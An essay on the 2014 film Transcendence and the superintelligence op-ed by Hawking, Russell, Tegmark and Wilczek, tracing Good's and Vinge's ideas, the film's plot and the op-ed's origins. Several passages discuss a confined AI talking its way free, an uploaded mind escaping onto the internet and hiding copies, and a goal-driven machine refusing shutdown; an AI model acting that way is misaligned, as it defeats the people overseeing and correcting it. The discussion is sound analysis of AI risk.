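# The 2014 film Transcendence and the op-ed on superintelligent machines by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

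## The film, the four authors and the ideas they drew on

*Transcendence* is an American science fiction film about an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher whose wife and best friend copy his mind into a computer as he is dying. Wally Pfister, until then a cinematographer, directed it, and Johnny Depp played the researcher. Warner Bros. opened it across the United States on 18 April 2014. The next day the Huffington Post published a short opinion article by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, who used the film to warn about machines more intelligent than people. In the lightly edited version that the London newspaper The Independent ran on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction was tempting but "potentially our worst mistake in history".

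### The four authors

Hawking was by far the most famous of the four. He was director of research in Cambridge's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and he worked on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory. *A Brief History of Time* had made him one of the few living physicists most newspaper readers could name. Wilczek, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, which binds the particles inside atomic nuclei. Tegmark, also at MIT, was a cosmologist who had recently published *Our Mathematical Universe*, a popular book about the idea that physical reality is a mathematical structure.

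Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. He was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. The textbook already cited work on "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to stay benevolent towards people, so the subject was not new to Russell when the film came out.

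"The physicists' op-ed" is therefore a loose label, and "Hawking's op-ed" is a looser one, though headline writers preferred it. The Independent began its headline with Hawking's name, as did TechRadar with *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. The label matters when judging the article's authority, because Wilczek's Nobel Prize for work on the strong force is little evidence that he could predict how machine intelligence would develop. Russell was the one with professional standing in AI, and even he was forecasting far beyond anything that AI researchers had built.

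The authors also had ties to the small group of organisations that already studied the danger. Moss (2014), in a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisory board members of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre. Scientific American reported that Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The op-ed names both organisations among the few doing serious work on the problem. The author notes in The Independent give the four men's university posts, prizes and books, but not these connections.

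### The ideas

Very little in the op-ed was new in 2014. Its central idea was almost fifty years old and came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who in 1965 held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an **intelligence explosion**. He was hopeful about it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted him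 while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film with the murderous computer HAL 9000.

Writers now mostly say **superintelligence** where Good said ultraintelligence. The word means a machine intelligence far more capable than people in nearly every field of thought. A superhuman chess program is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. The best-known user of the term is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014, about eleven weeks after the op-ed. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* as a study of where AI might go and what it could do to human civilisation.

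The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the **singularity** its modern sense. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored, argued that technology would soon create something more intelligent than people, and that this would be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word itself was older. Vinge quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of John von Neumann talking about an approaching singularity in human history, but he thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge the superhuman intellect was the essential part. He listed four ways to get one:

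- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The film and the op-ed came out about a third of the way through that period, which has not yet ended as of 2026.

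Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but acknowledged that it could fail. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If the minority was right, computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off too early for a singularity to occur.

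Many people who used the word "singularity" in 2014 had picked it up from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*. Kurzweil argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools speeds up work on the next, and that people would merge with their machines and so become the superhuman intelligences themselves. He believed he could plot the trend leading to the singularity, whereas Vinge used the word for the point where forecasting breaks down. Kurzweil was also more hopeful, and looked forward to humanity continuing in better bodies, while Vinge wrote in his abstract that soon after superhuman intelligence arrives "the human era will be ended". Their ideas overlap, though, because Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI, since evolution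 had already solved the hardest problems.

The film takes something from each. Depp's character, Will Caster, describes a machine with a full range of human emotions and more analytical power than everyone who has ever lived. In the line that The Christian Post quoted, he adds, "Some scientists refer to this as the 'singularity'. I call it 'transcendence'." At this point he is describing only a superintelligent computer, and the merging of person and machine comes later in the plot. Warner Bros. titled one of the trailers "Singularity", which fits Vinge's guess in 1993 that the notion would loom larger until it became commonplace. The op-ed repeats Caster's equation of "singularity" with "transcendence", credits Good with the mechanism and Vinge with the name, and does not mention Kurzweil.

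**Mind uploading** is the film's route to superhuman intelligence, though it isn't one of the four routes on Vinge's list. It means copying the structure or activity of a brain into a computer so that the computer thinks as the person did. No one person invented the idea. Science fiction writers had used it for decades, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure for it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Kurzweil made it part of his forecast. An engineer could in principle copy a mind without understanding how it works, whereas building one from scratch, as in ordinary AI research, seems to require at least some idea of what to build.

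The **control problem** is how to keep a machine more capable than people acting as they intend. Bostrom's book made the name standard, but Good had already raised the problem in his paper. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo and History of Information both quote the passage but stop just before that condition.

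Vinge quoted the clause and thought Good had not followed it far enough. He considered two methods of control that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. One was to confine the machine and let people examine its output before using it. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within some years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The other method was to build rules into the machine. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Both replies are thought experiments, and the first assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. The second is harder to dismiss because it requires only that rival builders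 care about performance.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like his prisoner's, which is only faster than a human one. He doubted that speed mattered most. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, might still never arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would exceed human minds as human minds exceed a dog's, and he admitted that nobody could say much about what it would be like.

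An **existential risk**, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if civilisation later recovered, but a bloodless dictatorship that lasted for ever might. Vinge had described both kinds of risk before the term existed. He listed physical extinction as one possible outcome of the singularity, and thought that a world in which human-like minds survived only as components of larger machines might be more frightening.

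Most of this vocabulary is missing from the op-ed. In The Independent's text, "singularity" appears once, in quotation marks, and "existential risk" appears only in the name of the Cambridge centre. The authors wrote of "an explosive transition" and of whether AI "can be controlled at all", phrases a reader could follow without having heard of Good or Bostrom.

### What AI could do in early 2014

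To show that AI was moving fast, the authors cited examples that newspaper readers would know: self-driving cars, the computer that won at *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana.

The *Jeopardy!* winner was Watson, an IBM system that beat two former champions of the American quiz show in February 2011. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each against many kinds of evidence, and buzzed in when the best answer's confidence score was high enough. Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, announced only in April 2014, turned speech into text and matched the request to one of a limited set of services, such as setting an alarm or looking up the weather. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads with an employee ready to take the wheel.

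Each of these did only the job or few jobs that engineers had built it to do. Watson, for example, could not drive. More importantly, none could design a better version of itself, the ability on which Good's argument depends. The authors themselves called the products "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology, and expected them to seem minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. The list is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence was possible, but better evidence that large companies had begun to spend heavily.

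The list also omits the research that turned out to matter most. From 2012 on, neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights) had been beating older methods at recognising objects in photographs. The leading systems of 2026 descend from that work, not from the well-known systems the op-ed named. One general-purpose model now answers quiz questions, holds a long conversation, works through difficult mathematics and writes working software from a description in ordinary English. In 2014, answering quiz questions took a dedicated IBM project, and no machine could write software from such a description. The authors were right that the achievements of 2014 would soon look modest. That doesn't settle whether the rest of their argument holds, because a forecast of rapid progress is a much weaker claim than a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

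### The three weeks in dates

The film and the two versions of the op-ed all appeared within three weeks. Warner Bros. Pictures' notice, *TRANSCENDENCE Los Angeles Premiere Thursday, April 10, 2014* (2014), places the film's premiere at the Regency Village Theater in Los Angeles. CBS News' *Johnny Depp flies solo at "Transcendence" red carpet premiere* also places it in Los Angeles, though some accounts say New York. The studio gave the national opening as 18 April, while CBS gave it as Thursday 17 April, possibly because it was counting evening previews.

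*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) both date the Huffington Post article to 19 April in their reference lists. Bloggers shared the article, including Wei, who quoted its closing paragraphs in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The film opened in Britain a week later than in the United States, according to the credits printed with BFI's (2014) review, so it had been in British cinemas for six days when The Independent ran its version of the article.

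| Date (2014) | Event | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 April | *Transcendence* premieres in Los Angeles | Warner Bros. Pictures |
| Friday 18 April | The film opens across the United States | Warner Bros. Pictures |
| Saturday 19 April | The Huffington Post publishes the op-ed as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" | *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* |
| Friday 25 April | The film opens in the United Kingdom | BFI |
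| Thursday 1 May | The Independent publishes its lightly edited version | Hawking and colleagues |

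## What the film shows: an uploaded mind that becomes superintelligent

*Transcendence* opens after the disaster, with Max Waters, a neurobiologist played by Paul Bettany, describing a country that has lost the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Transcendence* (2014) quotes one of his opening lines: "They say there's power in Boston, some phone service in Denver." The rest of the film goes back to explain how this happened. Almost every step depends on a claim about what a machine mind could do, and some of those claims are much better than others.

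### From the lecture to the garden

Will Caster makes the biggest claim at the start, in a lecture at a conference called Evolve the Future. In the wording on IMDb, he tells the audience that the human capacity to reason has not changed in 130,000 years, and that their combined intellect "pales in comparison to the most basic A.I." That was plainly untrue of any AI in 2014. He goes on to describe an imagined machine with superhuman analytic power, human emotions and self-awareness, and only then introduces the singularity and his own name for it.

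Caster's "transcendence" is a machine that out-thinks people and also has feelings and self-awareness, neither of which Good's ultraintelligent machine needed. The version of the speech in the studio's production notes, available on the film website SAMDB, is shorter and lacks the sentence about the singularity. In the same notes, the director, Wally Pfister, defines singularity as "basically the uploading of the human brain into a super computer". Uploading alone would not produce what Caster describes, because an upload that ran at ordinary speed would be no cleverer than the person it came from.

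After the lecture, a member of Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT), a group that is attacking AI laboratories across the country, shoots Will with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, leaving him at most a month to live. *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* (Prisco, 2014) recounts that one of the researchers RIFT murdered had recently uploaded a monkey, and that Will's wife Evelyn (Rebecca Hall) decides to try the same with Will. She steals the quantum processors of PINN, the computer his laboratory had built in the hope of making it sentient, and she and Max set to work in an abandoned warehouse. PINN can already hold a conversation, but it becomes superintelligent only when combined with a human mind. Good's argument doesn't require an uploaded mind, and AI has since come a long way without one.

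When the copy wakes, it starts rewriting its own code while Max watches the log on a screen. The scene depicts Good's intelligence explosion. Stuart Russell said of a machine that can do this, in The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), that "there's no limit to how smart it can become". But the scene overlooks that if engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, the copy will not understand itself either. When Will was alive, he was an expert on AI but could not have said which of his own synapses to change. An upload could experiment on spare copies of itself, but that would probably take longer than it does on screen.

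The machine then asks for an internet connection. Max wants to shut it down, so Evelyn throws him out. RIFT kidnaps him and uses his phone to find her. She connects the machine to a satellite just before the group destroys the equipment. Once online, Will makes a fortune on the stock market and has Evelyn hire local people to build an underground data centre in Brightwood, a remote desert town. He spends two years there developing inventions in medicine, energy, biology and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules.

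Sick people come to Brightwood, and Will's microscopic machines heal them. The same machines let him take over their bodies from a distance; the review site Moria calls the patients an army of volunteers whom he can physically inhabit. RIFT, hoping to frighten the public, publishes a video of one man lifting an 800-pound object. Seth Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, points out that the video attracts new volunteers instead. Joseph Tagger (Morgan Freeman), who once taught Will, Evelyn and Max, visits with an FBI agent, and both conclude that someone has to stop Will. The government joins forces with RIFT. By now the machines are spreading around the world by wind and water, and they have begun to remove pollution and disease.

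Max and RIFT write a virus that would delete Will but also bring down the networks he has spread into. Evelyn, now afraid of him, agrees to carry it in her own body so that Will takes it in when he uploads her. She finds him in a new body of living tissue that he has printed, and he knows at once why she has come. The attackers shell the site, destroy much of its power supply and fatally wound Evelyn. RIFT's leader, Bree (Kate Mara), threatens to kill Max unless Will accepts the virus. Will has only enough power left to heal Evelyn or upload the virus. He uploads the virus to save Max, giving up his own life and Evelyn's. Networks fail across the world. Three years later Max visits the couple's old garden in Berkeley, where a metal cage that blocks radio signals has protected some of the particles. A drop of water falls from a sunflower and cleans a puddle of oil.

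### Is the machine still Will?

Evelyn believes that the voice in the warehouse is her husband's. Max thinks that an uploaded Will could only be an imitation, which is a version of the copy objection to uploading. Copying a brain, like copying a letter, ought to leave the original where it was. If Will had recovered from the bullet, he and the program would both have remembered the same wedding. They could not both be Will, because there would have been two of them, and the man would have had the better claim. It would be strange if the program became Will merely because the man then died.

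The philosopher Bernard Williams made an argument of this form in the 1950s, about a man who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. If that could happen to one man, it could happen to his brother too, and they could not both be Fawkes.

Defenders of uploading usually reply that a person is a pattern, not a particular lump of matter. On this view, which philosophers call psychological continuity, someone in the future is you if enough of your memories, intentions and character carry over to them through an unbroken chain of causes. The uploaded Will remembers Evelyn because the living Will knew her, so he meets this standard. Derek Parfit, who worked through many such cases in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, accepted that two copies could not both be identical with the original. He concluded that, in survival, people should care about psychological continuity rather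 than identity, and two copies can both be continuous with the original. If Parfit was right, Evelyn could accept Max's whole argument and still have most of what she wanted.

The screenwriter, Jack Paglen, avoids the hardest case by having Will's body die, so Evelyn never has to choose between the man and his copy. But the problem returns when Will copies himself to the internet and RIFT wrecks the machines he came from. If copying makes somebody new, the Will who runs Brightwood is a copy of a copy, and the program in the warehouse died without anyone mourning it. Near the end, a flesh-and-blood Will also appears at a site still run by Will's computers. Paglen leaves open whether one mind occupies both or there are two Wills.

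The rewritten code is a more serious test for the psychological view, because continuity comes in degrees. A program that has changed itself every day for two years may have an unbroken history back to the man who gave the lecture and still have almost nothing in common with him. The same is true of a child and the old woman she becomes, though that change is spread over eighty years. So Evelyn could be right about the machine on its first night, and Max could be right about it two years later.

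Early in the film Tagger asks PINN whether it can prove that it is self-aware, and PINN asks whether he can prove that he is. The New Atlantis calls this the script's "most mind-twisting moment", and Baum treats it as a running joke about a serious problem. A good enough imitation could give any answer that a conscious machine, or Will himself, could give. Evelyn therefore has to judge the machine by its conduct, which is mixed. It watches her constantly, but it also dies with her. In the closing narration Max says that Will made the garden, like everything else, so that he and Evelyn could be together. Because Max was the doubter, this is as near as Paglen and Pfister come to an answer. But it is still only evidence about behaviour, and the machine could be conscious without being Will, or have all of Will's habits and experience nothing.

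### Could anyone stop it?

Whether the upload is really Will matters little to the FBI, because a faithful copy with free access to the world's networks would be as hard to stop as an impostor. His origin as a person does matter for control, because engineers who built a superintelligence from scratch would face a different problem.

An uploaded mind brings its goals with it from a human life. Evelyn wanted to cure disease and repair the environment, and the uploaded Will sets out to do both for her. Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times that built machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them, and that a more intelligent machine is more likely to complete the objective it has. The danger is then a badly chosen objective, which is why Russell dismissed the Hollywood plot about a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. Will doesn't hate anyone either,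 but he is dangerous in the way that any person with too much power is. Freeman, discussing Tagger in the production notes, quoted the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. However, a mind that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the goals it inherited.

There is also more reason to think an upload is conscious. If the activity of neurons produces experience, a complete copy of that activity probably does too, and this argument doesn't apply to a machine with a quite different design. Locus' *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014) makes a similar point about emotion. Since emotion is part of human thinking, a copied personality ought to be as emotional as anybody else, though older stories about disembodied minds, such as the film versions of Curt Siodmak's 1942 novel *Donovan's Brain*, tend to make them cold and menacing. Whether a machine has experiences hardly matters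 for controlling it, however, because a program that felt nothing could still trade shares and hide copies of itself.

Will's rise to power doesn't depend on anything specific to uploads. He improves his code, escapes, gets money, hires people and then builds things that nobody else can build. Vice's *The pop singularity of Transcendence* compares this with the "Busy Child" in James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, an AI that breaks out and eventually takes matter apart for its own use. People have acted out such an escape in the AI box experiment, in which one player plays a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. Will does not need to be persuasive, because his keeper is in love with him and armed men are on the way. Vinge's imaginary prisoner had to spend years influencing its masters, and the film's version of how confinement fails seems at least as plausible.

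Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls Will "a fairly soft takeoff", meaning that his power grows slowly enough for people to respond. Many commentators expect a real superintelligence to be more powerful than Will. Even so, every early attempt to stop him makes things worse. The shooting leads to the upload, the raid puts him on the internet, and the video brings him recruits. The virus works only because he agrees to take it, which he does because he cares about Evelyn and she cares about Max. A machine built to pursue some objective would have a reason to refuse, since it could not complete the objective once it was off, and it might have no attachment strong enough to change its decision. The ending therefore depends on Will's attachment to Evelyn, a safeguard that came with the upload and that engineers starting from scratch would have to build themselves.

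### Who was right at the end

Viewers can easily leave the film on the machine's side. Will has healed the sick and cleaned the rivers, and he accepts death to save a man who helped write the virus. The particles in the garden are still cleaning up after people, while the humans have wrecked their own civilisation because they were afraid of him. In *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*, a feature published before the film's release, Zeitchik wrote that there was "a decent chance the audience should be rooting for the machine". Prisco guessed that most viewers end up believing that the upload was Will and that he meant well. Paglen told the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God* that he wrote with the idea that there are "no real good guys or bad guys, just shifting points of view".

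Two reviewers disagreed about whether the film was hostile to technology. Flick Filosopher's *Transcendence review* (2014) complained of "anti-science crap" and a neo-Luddite attitude, while Danaylov (2014), in *Transcendence*, a post on a singularity blog, was relieved to find a Hollywood film not made by "sensationalist Luddites".

Baum is the only one of these reviewers who works through the question. He argues that without the internet and other electronics, people can survive on Earth for at most about a billion years, but that with this technology they could settle space and last many orders of magnitude longer. Will was heading towards space too. He appears to be sentient and happy, and his effects on the world look good so far, so he would more likely than not have kept improving it. Baum concludes that the characters were wrong to destroy Will if the collapse is permanent, but right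 if it is temporary, because they would then have gained time to think more carefully about AI before anybody launches another one.

Baum found the extent of the collapse unclear. But Max's opening narration mentions electric power in one city and telephones in another, which sounds more like a country partly repaired than one that has lost electronics permanently. If so, Baum's reasoning supports the people who built the virus.

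The weakest step is inferring from Will's good record that he means well. A machine with bad intentions would also behave well while people could still stop it, so two years of healing the sick prove little. His last decision is better evidence, because by then he had nothing to gain from pretending. But it is evidence only about his motives, and the people outside Brightwood did not have it when they had to choose. They knew he could control his patients' bodies and had released self-copying machines into everyone's air and water without asking. Fearing him would have been reasonable even if he was benevolent.

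This makes *Transcendence* an odd film to use for a warning about AI, because someone who took it as a fable might conclude that the worst mistake was attacking the machine. The op-ed does not rely on the plot. Its opening sentence, as a blog reposted it under the heading of HuffPost's *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), mentions two of the stars and "clashing visions for the future of humanity" and then moves on to real AI. The film supports the warning on a narrower point, which is that nobody could switch Will off without his consent. In *Transcendence brave but counter productive*, Chace credited Pfister with trying to make audiences consider important questions, but thought the execution too poor for him to succeed.

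### What scientists thought of the science

Russell reviewed the film for the Huffington Post on 29 April, ten days after the op-ed. He called some of its technology "a non-starter" but thought the basic premise of superhuman AI quite possible. He added that AI researchers, like nuclear physicists and genetic engineers before them, had to take seriously the possibility of success. The AI entrepreneur Barney Pell wrote on the technology site Recode on 1 May that the film's self-organising particles "could quite possibly violate laws of physics".

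Michel Maharbiz, one of the film's advisers, agreed with Pell. Pfister had flown Maharbiz, a Berkeley engineer, and the Berkeley neuroscientist Jose Carmena to Los Angeles, where they spent ten hours going through the script line by line. In an interview for the Sloan Science and Film piece "Transcendence", Maharbiz said that the nanotechnology scenes "violate tons of laws of thermodynamics", citing the solar panels that rebuild themselves. Rebuilding a broken panel takes energy, and doing it a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power, which has to come from somewhere.

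Maharbiz was also amused that a vast sentient machine uploads itself to a satellite in thirty-two seconds, when he couldn't download a YouTube clip in that time. The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. At only one byte for each, the transfer would need about 25 terabits a second, far more than any satellite link could carry.

Uploading a mind is further from existing science than Carmena's and Maharbiz's laboratory work might suggest. Carmena explained that his group records the activity of neurons and uses machine learning to translate it into an intention, such as moving an arm or a cursor. He saw "a huge leap" from there to uploading subjective experience, and did not know whether anyone could upload even a monkey. Maharbiz had helped write a paper on whether scientists could record every neuron in a mouse's brain, and the answer was that they were a long way from doing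 so. Both advisers sound more enthusiastic in the studio's production notes, where Carmena calls the premise "inspiring and futuristic" and Maharbiz says that researchers are already working on many of the issues in the film's first half. The notes were written to promote the film, so the interview is the better guide to what they thought.

Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, was not quite an outside critic. He had also talked to Pfister, and Bettany read Koch's book on consciousness to prepare for the part of Max. Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) featured Koch on the radio with Russell on 9 May to explain what uploading a mind would take.

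Miller (2014), reviewing the film as an AI researcher in *Transcendence*, would have forgiven its lack of realism if its world had been consistent, but he found that it was not. He also called AI "(at best) decades away from being ethically interesting", an estimate that now looks wrong. The New Atlantis objected that quantum computing had nothing to do with AI. Prisco liked the film and thought uploading was feasible in principle, but worried that the present-day setting would make people expect it very soon. Paglen had chosen that setting because, he told Zeitchik, he wanted "as few leaps as possible".

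### Production, box office and reviews

Paglen developed the idea with his wife, a computer scientist, and the producer Annie Marter, who had read about the singularity. The script appeared on the 2012 Black List, a survey of Hollywood's favorite unproduced screenplays. Pfister, who had won an Oscar as Christopher Nolan's cinematographer, was directing his first film, and Nolan was an executive producer. Elon Musk appears briefly as himself in the audience for Will's lecture. Chace thought this very appropriate because Musk had recently invested in the AI company Vicarious.

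The film was a commercial failure. It opened fourth in North America, taking $10.9 million in its first weekend, and grossed $103 million worldwide, including $23 million from North America and about $20 million from China. Estimates of its budget run from $100 million to $150 million. Cinemas keep roughly half of box office takings, so the film must have lost a good deal even if it cost only $100 million, though Prisco argued that it had earned that amount back.

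Most critics disliked the film. On Rotten Tomatoes, 19% of 228 reviews were favourable. Metacritic's average of critics' marks is 42 out of 100, so reviews were more often lukewarm than harsh. Richard Corliss called it "provocative but ponderous" in his Time review, *Transcendence Movie Review* (2014). Michael Atkinson, in the BFI magazine Sight & Sound, found "vast plot holes" but also large and troublesome ideas that were handled too timidly. Opening-weekend audiences gave it a C+.

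Some prominent critics dissented. Richard Roeper of the Chicago Sun-Times gave the film an A and called it "the best kind of science fiction", and Kenneth Turan of the Los Angeles Times praised the cast and the script's intelligence.

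## How the op-ed was written and published

The op-ed came out on the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, before most readers could have seen the film, and very little of the text depends on it. Its most quoted sentence, that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" but might also be the last, dates back to slides Stuart Russell had shown in Beijing eight months earlier.

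### The "biggest event" line

People usually attribute the sentence to Hawking, but Russell had been working towards it since the 1990s. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping control of AI, Russell traces the idea behind it to a comic novel, David Lodge's *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question unsettles the critics, because they have been more interested in defeating each other than in finding the truth. Russell thought the leading figures in AI deserved a similar question, "What if you succeed?"

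Russell and Peter Norvig titled the last section of their 1995 textbook "What If We Do Succeed?". The section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to worry that superhuman AI might turn out badly, though Russell remembers them as mostly outsiders to the field. By 2013 he had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

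That August he put it to his colleagues. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which the Future of Humanity Institute (2013) called the main international gathering of AI researchers, met in Beijing, and on Friday 9 August Russell chaired a panel there called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?". The organisers' web listing, IJCAI's *Slides and other material*, has it under the duller title "Panel on the impact of AI on society". Four people joined him:

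- Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester, a recent president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society;
- Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who had helped write a set of British principles for robotics;
- Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford;
- Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car.

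Russell began *The Future of AI*, his slides for the panel, by asking why anyone does AI research. His answer was that researchers want to create intelligent systems, assume that more intelligence is better, and believe they can succeed because only ingenuity and physics limit them. He added that progress was accelerating and that an industrial and military race was under way. Next he quoted I. J. Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Under the quotation he wrote "Success would be the biggest event in human history". He saved the rest of the sentence for the next slide, which repeated the text and added "and perhaps the last event in human history", a play on Good's "last invention".

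He then asked the panel how AI would evolve and what the best and worst plausible outcomes for the world were. He also asked whether researchers could affect the outcome, whether the solutions would be technical or societal, and what people should do now.

The fullest record of the discussion is Bryson's blog post *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013), written later that month. The session lasted ninety minutes, about half of it open discussion, which she remembered as "intense but cordial". The panellists had worried about attendance because it was a Friday afternoon, the contributed talks were over and people could visit the city instead. But the hall was full, more so than for many of the plenary lectures. The turnout complicates the op-ed's picture, the following spring, of complacent experts, though people may have come mainly to hear Thrun, and their attendance doesn't show that they were doing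 research on the subject.

The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Bryson pointed out that whole cultures, languages and species have disappeared. One optimist, whom she declined to name, answered that this had only ever happened to some group, not to everyone. "Groups are getting bigger," she replied. An audience member asked what the panel recommended. As Bryson recalled it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists working on biological weapons had done under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists. Bryson wanted designers to avoid machines that care about social status, so that a robot would neither suffer as a subordinate nor wish to be in charge. Thrun was extremely optimistic, and she thought he perhaps just wanted people not to be afraid.

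Bryson admitted that she was already forgetting the details, so her account is only roughly reliable. She recalled that Russell resisted the label "AI ethics", which she would have used for the panel's topic. This fits the op-ed well, since it never uses the word "ethics" and treats the danger as a practical problem that people have neglected.

In November 2013 Russell tried the material on a different audience, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. His listeners were mostly retired and not scientists. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies in a catastrophe, people learn to live for ever, people invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last because it would help people avoid catastrophes and achieve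 immortality and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He also compared it with the arrival of the aliens, a comparison that the op-ed repeats, and ended by saying that it would be the biggest event in humanity's future and perhaps the last.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes the Dulwich talk as the first time he tried out his ideas in public, and says the op-ed's sentence came from it. The Beijing slides are three months older, but he presumably did not count an audience of specialists as the public.

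The wording changed before it reached the newspapers. In Beijing, only a "perhaps" softened the second half, while the op-ed says that AI might be the last event "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". This condition turns a provocation into an argument for research, since it implies that people can learn to avoid them. The sentence also became less clear. To AI researchers, "success" meant reaching the field's old goal of human-level or superhuman machines. Newspaper readers saw "success in creating AI" one paragraph after a list of AI products that they could already buy or read about, and had to work out for themselves that "AI" now meant something much more powerful.

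Russell kept using the line. In the preface to *Human Compatible*, he presents the whole book as an explanation of why the biggest event might be the last and how to make sure it is not. In 2021 the BBC chose him as the first computer scientist to give its Reith Lectures, an annual radio series. He called the opening lecture "The Biggest Event in Human History", according to a notice of the same title from his Berkeley research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

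### Who wrote it, and when

Russell gives the only detailed first-hand account of the days around publication. In April 2014 he was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio (NPR) called to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, which had just opened in the United States. He had read plot summaries and reviews but had not seen the film, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. He had just added a stop in Boston to his trip home so that he could attend a Defense Department meeting. He took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing the film, sat in the second row, and shrank down in his seat as activists who feared superintelligent AI gunned down a Berkeley professor of AI.

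The interview may have been the one Science Friday broadcast on 9 May. If so, Russell got the network slightly wrong, since The World credits the programme to Public Radio International. In it he returned to the comparison he had made in Beijing, saying he thought the nuclear physicists wished they had taken the social impact of their work seriously much earlier. The op-ed leaves out this comparison and makes the same point with the aliens, which require less historical explanation.

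Russell dates the op-ed to 19 April in his next sentence. Cameron (2014) gives the same date in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, written a month after the event, but one published reply gives 14 April. The op-ed's opening, which has the film making its debut "this weekend", fits either date, because someone writing on Monday 14 April could have meant the coming weekend. But Russell puts the op-ed after the film's release, which rules out the 14th, and copies made by bloggers such as Wei date from the 22nd. Saturday 19 April is almost certainly right.

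That date leaves little time for the events Russell describes. The film opened on Friday 18 April, with perhaps some previews the evening before, so he would have had about a day to take the call in Iceland, fly to Boston, see the film and approve a text with three co-authors. He never says that he saw it first. The four men had probably finished most of the text before any of them had watched the film, or at least before he had. They could have written it without seeing the film, which they refer to in only two sentences. One names its stars and the other mentions Caster's word for the singularity, and anyone could have got both from the publicity. Russell calls the piece "a review of *Transcendence*", but it says little about the film. He gave his opinions about the film's technology in a fuller review ten days later.

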